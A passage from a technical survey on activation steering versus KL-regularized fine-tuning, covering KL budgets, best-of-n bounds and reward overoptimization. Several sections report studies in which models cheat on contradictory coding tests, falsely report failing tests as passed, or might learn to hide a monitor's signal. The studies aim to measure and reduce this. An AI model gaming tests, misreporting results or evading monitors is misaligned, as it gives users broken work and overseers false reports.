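Two vectors with the same κ can then differ only in how well their directions produce the behavior. If they have equal length, vᵀFv can still differ, and one vector may have a larger effect only because it disturbs the model more. The formula implies that doubling a small effect takes about four times the KL divergence. The tilt roughly follows this pattern in the 20% example, where raising the gain from 20 points to 45 multiplies the divergence by 4.3.

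Luo and colleagues applied the idea to a difference-in-means vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 960 other directions, with the strength of each set to give a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral prompts. They chose each strength using only those prompts, so the choice could not favor a direction that scored well on sycophancy. The table groups the other directions by their cosine similarity to the vector and gives the average effect on the model's preference between two answers.

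| Cosine similarity to the vector | Effect, as a share of the vector's own |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The direction clearly matters, since nearly opposite directions have nearly opposite effects. But a direction only loosely related to the vector had almost three-quarters of its effect, and unrelated directions had over a quarter. A good result at a fixed KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a developer has found the one right direction. The data cover only one behavior at one layer of one model.

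A difference-in-means vector isn't always the most efficient direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between the difference in means and a direction designed to detect the concept, in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At equal KL on neutral text, an intermediate direction changed sentiment 27–56% more than the difference in means did. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the direction matched those used to test it, and it also varied by layer, so it doesn't support a general rule for choosing a direction.

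### Distributions that steering cannot reach

Even the best steering vector may not match the tilt. A vector added just before Llama-3-8B's output layer has 4,096 adjustable numbers, while the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the vector cannot produce most patterns of logit shifts. A fixed vector also shifts the logits in the same way regardless of the preceding text.

Suppose a model starts with A or B equally often. After either letter, it writes "4" with probability 20%, "7" with probability 20% and something else otherwise. The right answer is "4" after A and "7" after B, so the model succeeds 20% of the time. The tilt at β = 1 raises the probability of "4" only after A and of "7" only after B. The tilted model succeeds 40% of the time and diverges from the original by 0.11 nats. A vector that always makes the same edit at the second position has to raise both digits after both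 letters. If it raises their logits by 1, the model succeeds only 32% of the time and diverges slightly more, by 0.12 nats.

Adding the vector at an earlier layer can help, as the distillation experiments found.

### MISVO: steering with a penalty based on KL

Entesari and colleagues built the half-variance rule into a steering method called Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO). It freezes all the weights and finds new vectors for each prompt, with a separate vector u_t for each position in the response. For a 512-token answer from Llama-3-8B, that is about 2.1 million numbers for one prompt, so MISVO is far more flexible than adding one fixed vector everywhere. It maximizes

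E[r(y)] − λ · ½ Σ_t u_tᵀ F_t u_t,

where F_t is the Fisher matrix at position t, averaged over text from the base model. The sum approximates sequence KL for small edits, so λ has the role that β has in training. The experiments used λ = 1.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set every u_t to zero, sample K responses and score them. These first responses come from the base model, so they also supply the estimate of F_t.
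2. Subtract from each response's reward the average reward of the others in the batch.
3. At each position, move u_t in the direction that makes tokens from better-than-average responses more likely and those from worse ones less likely.
4. Move u_t by −λF_t u_t as well, which shrinks it most in the directions that change the output most. Both moves use a step size of 0.1.
5. Sample K new responses from the steered model and repeat, for N rounds in total. Return the highest-scoring response from any round.

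Penalizing sequence KL itself would be simpler, but its gradient is hard to estimate. The gradient has two parts, the direct effect of u_t on the token at position t and the effect of that token on all the text after it. Estimates of the second part from a few samples are very noisy, and MISVO omits it. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient grows with the square of the vectors' size, so it is negligible for small edits, but the proof does not guarantee that it is negligible for large ones.

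The experiments compared MISVO with two alternatives that generate the same number of responses. Best-of-n samples n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. AISP, an earlier steering method, adds random perturbations to the last activations and averages the perturbations, giving more weight to those that led to high rewards. The number of responses was 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. The first task was to answer 500 questions from an online preference dataset, with a small reward model scoring the answers. The second was to solve 120 programming problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. For programming, the table shows the better of two AISP settings.

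| Task | Model | Best-of-n | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (reward) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Programming (tests passed) | LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

MISVO had the highest mean in six of the seven rows, counting its tie with best-of-n in the last. The margins are modest, and on programming they are about as large as the variation between random seeds. Part of each score comes from picking the best of hundreds of responses. On the smallest model, the average reward of each new batch rose as MISVO went on, which is better evidence that the steering itself works. AISP's average fell in later rounds, which is consistent with steering too hard.

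The extra search takes more time and memory. On the smallest model, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 GB of peak memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 GB for best-of-n.

### How far MISVO moved the model

Entesari and colleagues then measured reference-prefix KL for the smallest model on 100 of the questions. They also tried steering without a penalty, with a penalty on KL itself, and with a penalty on the vectors' squared length.

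| Method | Reward of the best response | Length of the vectors | Reference-prefix KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on KL itself | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | – | not measured |

MISVO's vectors were 28% shorter than those from steering without a penalty, and their KL divergence was 71% lower. If the vectors had kept their directions and KL divergence had grown with the square of their length, it would have fallen by only about half. The penalty therefore seems to have led the search toward directions that disturb the output less. Length was an even poorer predictor of KL divergence for AISP. Its vectors were almost eight times as long as MISVO's, which by the same rule would mean 60 times the KL divergence,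 but the measured ratio was 6.4.

Even MISVO moved the model by 47.5 nats per response. Responses had at most 512 tokens, so that is an average of at least 0.09 nats per token, which is too far for the theorem about small edits to guarantee much.

The reward column is harder to interpret. Penalizing the length left the model less than 1 nat from the base model, so picking the best of 256 responses should have earned about the same reward as ordinary best-of-256, but it earned 0.5 less. Chance or a difference in sampling could explain this gap. MISVO's lead over steering without a penalty is uncertain because it is only 0.3, which is smaller than the gap. Oddly, the penalty on KL itself produced a higher KL divergence than MISVO's approximation did. Gradient noise is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not test it.

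These six results can't go directly onto a plot of behavior against KL, because the reward comes from the best response found during the whole search, while the KL divergence describes the final steered model before any selection. A proper point would pair the final model's KL with its average reward.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n is a useful benchmark for both steering and training, because it changes neither activations nor weights and its KL divergence has a simple upper bound. Rank all possible responses by reward, and let U be the share of the base model's probability on responses that score no higher than the one chosen. For a single random response, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density at u is n·u^(n−1), which is also how much more likely best-of-n is than the base model to return that response. The KL divergence is therefore the average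 of ln n + (n − 1) ln U, which works out to

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 256, the formula gives 5.55 − 1.00, or about 4.5 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers have used it as an exact value. It is nearly exact when every response is very unlikely, but can be far too high when a few responses are common. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the 20% example, the best of three attempts succeeds 49% of the time at a true KL divergence of 0.21 nats, about half the 0.43 that the formula gives. With a 0/1 reward, best-of-n keeps the base model's mix of successful answers, so it lies exactly on the tilt's curve.

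The bound holds only when the changed distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence. For the reverse order, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − ln n, which is about 249 nats for n = 256.

The KL figure for MISVO is about ten times the one for best-of-256, 47.5 nats against 4.5, for 0.7 more reward, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. The 4.5 is a bound on sequence KL, and the 47.5 is a reference-prefix KL. The best-of-256 figure includes the effect of selecting a response, whereas the MISVO figure leaves out the selection that follows steering. Best-of-256 also used top-p sampling, which drops unlikely tokens before each draw and so adds to its distance from the base model's full distribution. Still, the gap is wide enough that any plot comparing steering with training should include best-of-n. According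 to Beirami and colleagues, several earlier studies found that best-of-n offered a better trade-off than KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

### Setting the strength from a KL limit

A developer can also set a KL limit first and calculate the steering strength from it. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) did this in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* to shorten models' written reasoning on mathematics problems. Their vector was the difference between the average activations for 50 concise solutions and 50 wordy ones, and they added it at every generated token. They aimed to keep the next-token divergence, KL(base ‖ steered), below ε = 0.001 nats.

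Their calculation uses two numbers. One, a, is the length of the change in the logits per unit of strength, and the other, L, limits how quickly that rate changes as the strength grows. They prove that

KL ≤ ¼a²s² + ¼aLs³ + (1/16)L²s⁴.

The strength is the largest s that keeps the right side below ε. When L is small, s = 2√ε / a, or about 0.063/a. The calculation takes a few seconds and requires no trial generations.

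In practice the limit is less strict than the formula suggests. Azizi and colleagues estimated a as the median over 50 activations, so about half of those activations were more sensitive than the estimate, and the bound may fail for them. The bound also weights all logits equally, including those of tokens the model would never choose, so the real divergence may be far below ε. Two vectors scaled with this formula can therefore have different KL divergences.

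On a set of 500 competition problems, steering more than halved the tokens per solution without lowering accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, and from 88.8% accuracy to 89.0%. QwQ-32B went from 4,508 tokens to 2,222, and from 93.8% to 94.2%. When the 7B model was steered at a range of strengths, its accuracy began to drop near the calculated strength. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one dataset, and a different ε would have given a different strength. None of the comparisons involved fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

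*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) measures the divergence instead of bounding it. Given the text so far, it tries several steering strengths and picks the largest whose next-token KL stays within a threshold. This avoids assumptions about curvature, but the method has to compute the steered distribution for each strength. Both methods limit only the divergence per token, so at 0.001 nats per token, a solution of 1,543 tokens could still accumulate about 1.5 nats.

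### A test at equal KL

No published study appears to have compared steering with KL-regularized fine-tuning of a language model at equal sequence KL. Entesari and colleagues did not compare MISVO with any form of weight training, and they leave a comparison with LoRA to future work. The nearest test is by Poupart and colleagues, who used game-playing networks and fine-tuned them without a KL penalty. In that test, fine-tuning gained more than steering on the chess network that imitates weaker players, but steering gained slightly more (0.418 nats against 0.412) on one that imitates stronger players.

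In that study's football experiment, a random vector with about the same KL divergence left the number of completed passes almost unchanged, so a random vector is a simple way to check that an effect comes from the direction. In the grid experiment, LoRA missed the target of 0.1 nats, averaging 0.138 with wide variation between runs, because the formula for the strength failed in one run. A calculated strength is therefore only a starting point, and the KL divergence still needs to be measured afterward.

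A direct test on a language model could proceed like this:

1. Choose one base model, one reward and one set of training prompts. Set aside calibration prompts for measuring KL and test prompts for the final comparison.
2. Build a difference-in-means vector. Train a second vector and the full weights on the same objective, average reward minus β times sequence KL, with at least four values of β. Include best-of-n and a random vector as baselines.
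3. Fix several KL budgets in advance, such as 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 nats. For each vector, search for the strength that meets each budget on the calibration prompts, without looking at the behavior. For the trained weights, use saved models on either side of the budget and interpolate between their results.
4. On the test prompts, sample from every changed model with the same settings and no truncation. Measure sequence KL from the full next-token distributions, and record reference-prefix KL and response length as well.
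5. Score the same responses for the reward and for a quality measure that played no part in training, because a high reward can also come from overoptimization. Compare the methods at each budget, with uncertainty intervals over prompts and training runs.

Rescaling the finished weight change, as Poupart and colleagues did, would match each budget more exactly than interpolation. But the rescaled model would no longer be a solution to the KL-regularized objective, so this would test a different method.

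The number of prompts also affects how precisely KL divergence can be measured. In Entesari and colleagues' measurements, MISVO's KL divergence had a standard deviation of 12.9 nats across prompts, so the mean over 100 prompts has a standard error of 1.3 nats. That is precise enough to distinguish 47 nats from 162, but a comparison at a budget of 3 nats might need many more prompts, depending on how much the divergence varies at that level.

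Comparing the two vectors would help explain any difference. If the trained vector matched the trained weights and the difference-in-means vector fell short of both, the problem would be the choice of direction, and a better method for finding vectors could fix it. If the trained vector also fell short, the likely cause would be the limits of a fixed edit, although poor optimization could produce the same result.

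## Setting the strength and detecting reward overoptimization

Measuring both methods at equal KL divergence makes a comparison fair, but a developer still has to decide how much KL divergence to allow. Raising the proxy reward helps only while the quality it stands for also rises. Researchers have measured the point where quality stops rising in training with a reward model, but they have hardly measured it for steering.

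### How quality rises and then falls

Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of true quality, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

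The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score's gain over the base model:

best-of-n: d · (c − k·d)
reinforcement learning: d · (c − k·ln d)

The constants c and k differ between the two methods and between proxies. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
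|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | (c/2k)² | exp(2c/k − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | c²/4k | k · exp(c/k − 1) |
| KL divergence where the gain is back to zero | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

With c = 1 and k = 0.25, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and falls to zero at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats.

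One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but holds water. Of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy, with 0.23, and it scored 0.48 on the gold model. Of 100 answers, the highest-scoring on the proxy was about a tornado, with 0.90, but it scored −0.34 on the gold model. Results on single questions are erratic, however, and the best of 30,000 answers by proxy score was good again.

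Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score rises more slowly but doesn't fall. Larger proxies had a smaller k, so the gold score held up for longer. The size of the language model mattered much less, and the gold scores of models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

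"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested a KL penalty with various coefficients β. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on the KL divergence. In effect, β determined the KL divergence at which the run stopped. According to the paper, this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

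Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked higher. A KL budget that is safe for fine-tuning may therefore be too large or too small for a steering vector.

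### What later work added

The amount of preference data limits how much KL divergence is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, if true rewards follow a bell curve, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5. A thousand times as much data then supports about twice the KL budget and 38% more gain.

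Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting responses, without training any weights. The predicted shape explained 97–99% of the variation. Because p is unknown for a real chatbot, the formula shows how a budget should grow with data but not how many nats it should be.

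No single KL limit suits every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia language models with a bonus for varied output in place of a KL penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model showed severe overoptimization at a KL divergence where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not immediately collapse. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty kept models close to the base model.

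Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimizing a proxy reward led to a fall in the true reward in 19.3% of experiments with small simulated environments. To explain this, they represent a policy as a point recording how often it takes each action in each state, so that the proxy and true rewards each increase along a fixed direction. If the two directions are 30° apart, any step within 60° of the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Optimization starts out along the proxy's direction, but it has to turn when it reaches the edge of the possible policies, for instance when an action's probability hits zero. After a sharp enough turn, the true reward can fall. They derive a rule for stopping in time, but it requires a bound on the angle between the rewards, which nobody has for a chatbot's reward model.

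### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that whether a KL penalty can make an imperfect reward safe depends on how rare very large reward errors are. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, then for any chosen reward level and KL limit, some policy earns a higher proxy reward than that level while staying under the limit, with almost no change in true quality.

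Suppose the base model has a 1 in x² chance of writing a response whose error exceeds x. A developer wants to raise the average reward by at least 10, and the model achieves this by writing such responses slightly more often.

| Size of the error | Base probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Over 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
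| Over 1 billion | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 |

In the second row, the KL penalty is only 0.015 units of reward, even with a coefficient of 100. Almost all the responses are the same as before, so the user gains nothing. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

When errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence limits how far they can inflate the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption. It fails when a reward model systematically overrates agreement, and if independence usually held, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured would be hard to explain.

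Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of them overrated. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. A bounded reward rules out the extreme case. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may not find it. The same applies to a steered model, since the theorem concerns output distributions regardless of how a developer produces them. The theorem doesn't show whether a fixed vector could single out such rare responses.

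### Where a proxy enters steering

Overoptimization can happen without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n and similar methods must eventually lower true quality. A proxy can enter steering through the examples, training or the choice of settings.

The labels on contrast pairs are a proxy for the behavior a developer wants. Any flaws in the labels carry over into the steering vector, even though averaging doesn't search for them. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the difference-in-means vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks, so adding it produced the opposite of the intended behavior. A developer will notice a mistake like this as soon as they measure behavior. A less obvious flaw, such as sycophancy examples that are also more polite than the counterexamples,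 may cause problems only at high strength.

Choosing the layer and strength by a judge's score is a form of best-of-n over settings. If ten strengths are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Measuring the chosen setting again on new prompts removes this error but not the judge's bias, because a biased judge favors the same bad settings on every set of prompts.

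Training a vector on a reward applies the most optimization pressure, because every update is meant to raise the score. Under an objective similar to GRPO's, such as the one in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, training a vector would exploit a flawed reward just as training the weights would. BiPO carries a similar risk, because its preference pairs act as an implicit reward.

### Telling overoptimization from lost coherence

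Too much steering can also make the text incoherent. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) gives an example in which an existing method, MERA, made Gemma-2-2B answer a question by repeating the word "here". Simple measurements can usually distinguish this failure from overoptimization.

| | Proxy score | Independent quality score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful change | Rises | Rises | About the same |
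| Overoptimization | Rises | Levels off or falls | Often about the same |
| Lost coherence | Usually falls | Falls | Falls |

By this standard, the fall in AISP's average reward described earlier suggests lost coherence, because AISP was optimizing that same reward. The two problems can also occur together. A judge that scores only sycophancy may rate gibberish as an improvement because it contains no flattery.

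Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is low when a language model assigns a high probability to each token of a text. On refusal prompts, Gemma-2-2B's outputs had a perplexity of 18.1 when steered with MERA and 6.9 when steered with a difference-in-means vector. However, text that repeats one phrase can have very low perplexity, so a developer should also count repetitive or unfinished answers.

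In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of overoptimization in steering. They had language models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating, and used the stories to compute a difference-in-means vector for a task going badly. They then subtracted this vector from Qwen3.6-27B's activations on a coding task whose contradictory tests the model could pass only by cheating. The strengths below are fractions of the activation's length.

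| Strength | Runs with cheating | In honest runs, replies to a failed test that point out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would choose a strength of −0.5. In 13 of 20 episodes at that strength, the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. It had stopped cheating because it no longer identified test failures, and a user would have received broken code and been told it worked. General ability scores stayed largely stable between −0.25 and 0.25 and began to fall at −0.5, so a broader loss of ability probably contributed to the false reports. These figures come from one task and one model, and the study did not compare steering with fine-tuning.

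### Whether having few parameters protects a vector

The evidence so far suggests that a steering vector can exploit a reward, even though it has only thousands of adjustable numbers where a language model has billions. In the experiments described earlier, fixed vectors usually recovered most or all of the gain from reinforcement learning, and in image generators they also reproduced its losses of color and variety. A vector with enough capacity to produce nearly all of a real gain can probably produce many false ones too.

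A fixed vector may even be especially well suited to simple exploits. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that overrated apologies, which the language model exploited until training collapsed. A fixed vector is best at making the same change on every prompt. Apologizing more is roughly that kind of change, whereas giving better answers to varied questions requires varied changes. Training only a small number of parameters could therefore prevent some of the real improvement while still allowing the exploit. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly.

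The missing experiment would separately train a steering vector and the full weights of one language model on the same flawed reward, and track both with an independent scorer. The image study comes closest, but its human raters compared only the finished models. For a language model, the equal-KL test outlined earlier would need two changes. First, the reward would come from a small proxy model trained on about 20,000 pairs of responses labeled by a large gold model. Second, the proxy and gold models would both score every saved checkpoint, so that the gold score could be plotted against the proxy score and KL divergence.

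If having few parameters protects the steering vector from overoptimization, the vector should have a higher gold score than the fine-tuned weights at the same proxy score. If the two curves of gold score against proxy score coincide but the vector's curve ends at a lower proxy score, the vector is only a weaker optimizer, and stopping fine-tuning early would give the same protection. If the vector's gold score peaks at a lower proxy score, the vector is more prone to exploiting the reward.

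### Steering against reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. Meek and colleagues used the anti-cheating vectors described earlier to reduce reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B. They tested the model on 30 programming tasks, running each twice in its original version and twice in an impossible version with contradictory tests. Results on the original versions show whether steering harms ordinary ability.

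| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Difference in means, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference in means, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Difference in means, addition at −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Difference in means, addition at −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimized vector, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimized vector, addition at 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
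| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

All these methods nearly eliminated cheating. The differences in the last column are less certain because each percentage comes from only 60 runs. The unsteered model's 75% has a 90% interval of 65% to 83%, so the optimized vector's 82% doesn't show that steering made the model better at programming.

In these results, capping and addition did about equally well with the difference-in-means vector, and addition did better with the optimized vectors. Capping edits fewer activations, but the table shows no sign that this helps ordinary ability.

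Honest submissions may also have risen because steering makes the model more likely to submit whatever code it has, which counts as honest if it contains no cheating. The passages where the model declined to cheat often came just before it finished a task, so the vector points partly toward finishing. The original tasks provide a partial check, since a model that gave up too soon would solve fewer of them.

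Written rules worked about as well as steering. When the researchers added an instruction to ignore any rule that prevented passing the tests, the rules lost most of their benefit. They argue that steering would be more robust, but they didn't test steered models in this experiment.

The vectors also reduced reward hacking on ordinary written requests. The researchers chose new strengths using 91 of these requests, and the table gives results on the other 309. The "refusal-only" vectors were trained to promote statements that decline to cheat without mentioning code submission.

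| Method | Hacked the reward | Honest and complete | Degenerate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Difference in means, addition at −24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |
| Optimized for coding, addition at 20 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Refusal-only, cap at −25 | 18% | 74% | 8% |
| Refusal-only, addition at 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Refusal-only, addition at 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The last two rows show why one score isn't enough. Raising the strength from 24 to 28 halved the hacking rate, but the share of honest and complete answers barely changed because degenerate output almost doubled. The difference-in-means vector needed at least three times the strength used on code, so a strength chosen in one domain doesn't carry over to another.

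Transfer to lying was weaker. At each strength, the model wrote 120 stories in which the protagonist had something to lose by answering a question honestly. The protagonist lied in 33% of the stories without steering, 27% with the strongest steering away from cheating, and 56% with the strongest steering toward it. In stories about an exaggerated résumé, steering away from cheating increased lying from 70% to 90%.

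Meek and colleagues used the same language model, GLM-5, to label the passages used to build their vectors and to judge many of the results. Its original labels for cheating agreed only moderately with human labels (an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is perfect). If GLM-5 consistently misses some kind of cheating, the vectors may not reduce it and the evaluation may not detect it. The study did not compare steering with any fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether KL-regularized training on a better reward would have worked just as well.

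### Warning signs during training

Activations can also signal that a training run is about to fail. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* runs the same text through the current model and the base model at intervals during training and records the difference in their activations at every token. The warning signal is the share of the total squared difference that lies in the 10% of directions in which the base model's activations vary most. If the difference has a component of 3 in those directions and 4 outside them, the share is 9/25, or 36%.

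In stable runs, the share stayed well below the 10% expected by chance. In runs that later collapsed, it became more volatile and began to rise before the task score fell. After the first 50 updates, the method sets a threshold for each layer based on the share's median and usual variation so far. When the smoothed share stays above the threshold for several checks in a row, it removes the part of the gradient in the high-variance directions. With this correction, training remained stable for 2,000 steps. Intervening later gave worse scores.

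These runs used automatically checked rewards and little or no KL penalty, and the training reward itself collapsed. In an overoptimized chatbot, the proxy reward would still be rising, and nobody has shown that this signal detects overoptimization in that case. For now, the signal can complement an independent judge but not replace one.

A vector for the unwanted behavior can serve as a more specific monitor. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) computed a shortcut-taking direction in a base model, then again after reinforcement learning on programming problems. The directions were nearly identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), even when training had allowed the model to cheat. A developer can therefore compute such a direction before training and use it to score responses during training. The score shouldn't become part of the reward, because Meek and colleagues warn that a capable model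 may learn to hide the signal.

### Setting the strength for each activation

Vogels and colleagues calculate a separate strength for each token and layer. They collect activations from prompts where the model already shows the wanted behavior and reduce them to a few dimensions. They then find the distance from the average within which 95% of these activations fall, scaling distance by the spread in each direction. The strength is the largest s that keeps the steered activation within that distance.

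In one dimension, suppose the wanted activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 95% of them lie between about 6.1 and 13.9. If v has length 1, an activation at 4 gets a strength of 9.9 and one at 12 gets 1.9. An activation at 15 is above the range, so the rule moves it back by 1.1. In more dimensions, the steering line may miss the region, in which case the method moves the activation to the point on the line nearest the region. The method steers only at layers where the vector distinguishes the two kinds of prompt well.

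The researchers tested the rule on open-ended answers from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets. The table averages the results across models. The first column gives the share of unsuitable answers that steering corrected. The score is negative when steering did more harm than good.

| Method | Correction score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
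| Difference in means, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Difference in means, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The rule corrected more answers than a fixed strength did, but its text was slightly less fluent. Part of the gain in corrected answers may come from better tuning, since the comparison included only two fixed strengths and the best one could be a value that wasn't tested.

This rule protects coherence but offers little protection against overoptimization, because labeled examples define the region it treats as safe. If the examples of good behavior include answers that contradict users who are right, the rule will steer toward those answers too. It also doesn't limit KL divergence, since two activations equally typical of the wanted behavior may change the output very differently.

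### A stopping procedure

Combining these measurements gives a procedure for either method:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, for building the intervention, choosing its strength and testing the final choice.
2. Choose an independent scorer that played no part in labeling examples or giving rewards. An answer key or human raters are best. Another language model will do if it agrees with people on a sample and doesn't share the first judge's known biases.
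3. Raise the steering strength s from zero in small steps. For fine-tuning, train with several values of β and save each run at several stages.
4. At each setting, record the proxy score, the independent score, the share of degenerate answers, the response length and the sequence KL.
5. Find where the proxy score keeps rising but the independent score levels off or falls. Choose the weakest setting whose independent score is within one standard error of the best.
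6. Measure that setting once on the test prompts and read a sample of the answers.

For a chatbot that agrees too readily, the proxy might be the share of false claims it corrects. The independent score could be its accuracy on an equal mix of true and false claims. Suppose a sweep gives these results:

| s | False claims corrected | True claims confirmed | Accuracy on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
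| 0 | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 94% | 77% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |

The correction rate and overall accuracy diverge after s = 2. At s = 4, the chatbot corrects more than twice as many false claims as at the start but is no more accurate overall. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2 points, which is small enough to distinguish s = 2 from its neighbors but too large to find the best strength to one decimal place.

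The sweep takes less compute for steering, because trying another strength only requires generating more answers, while trying another β requires another training run. If Gao and colleagues' finding holds for the model in question, checkpoints from a single run can replace most of those extra runs. For a vector trained on a reward, both β and s are worth varying, since scaling a finished vector doesn't give the same result as training it with a different penalty.

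## Testing on inputs unlike those used to build the intervention

A developer builds and tunes an intervention on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and users send millions of others. Steering and KL-regularized fine-tuning can both fail on those new prompts, but for different reasons.

KL-regularized fine-tuning averages the reward and the KL penalty over the training prompts, as in the objective *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives. A prompt outside the training set adds neither reward nor penalty, so the objective doesn't depend on what the model does there. The penalty also does little to limit changes on rare training prompts. If 1% of the training prompts concern tax law and the model diverges from the base model by 10 nats on them, the average KL divergence rises by only 0.1 nats. At β = 0.1, that lowers the objective by 0.01.

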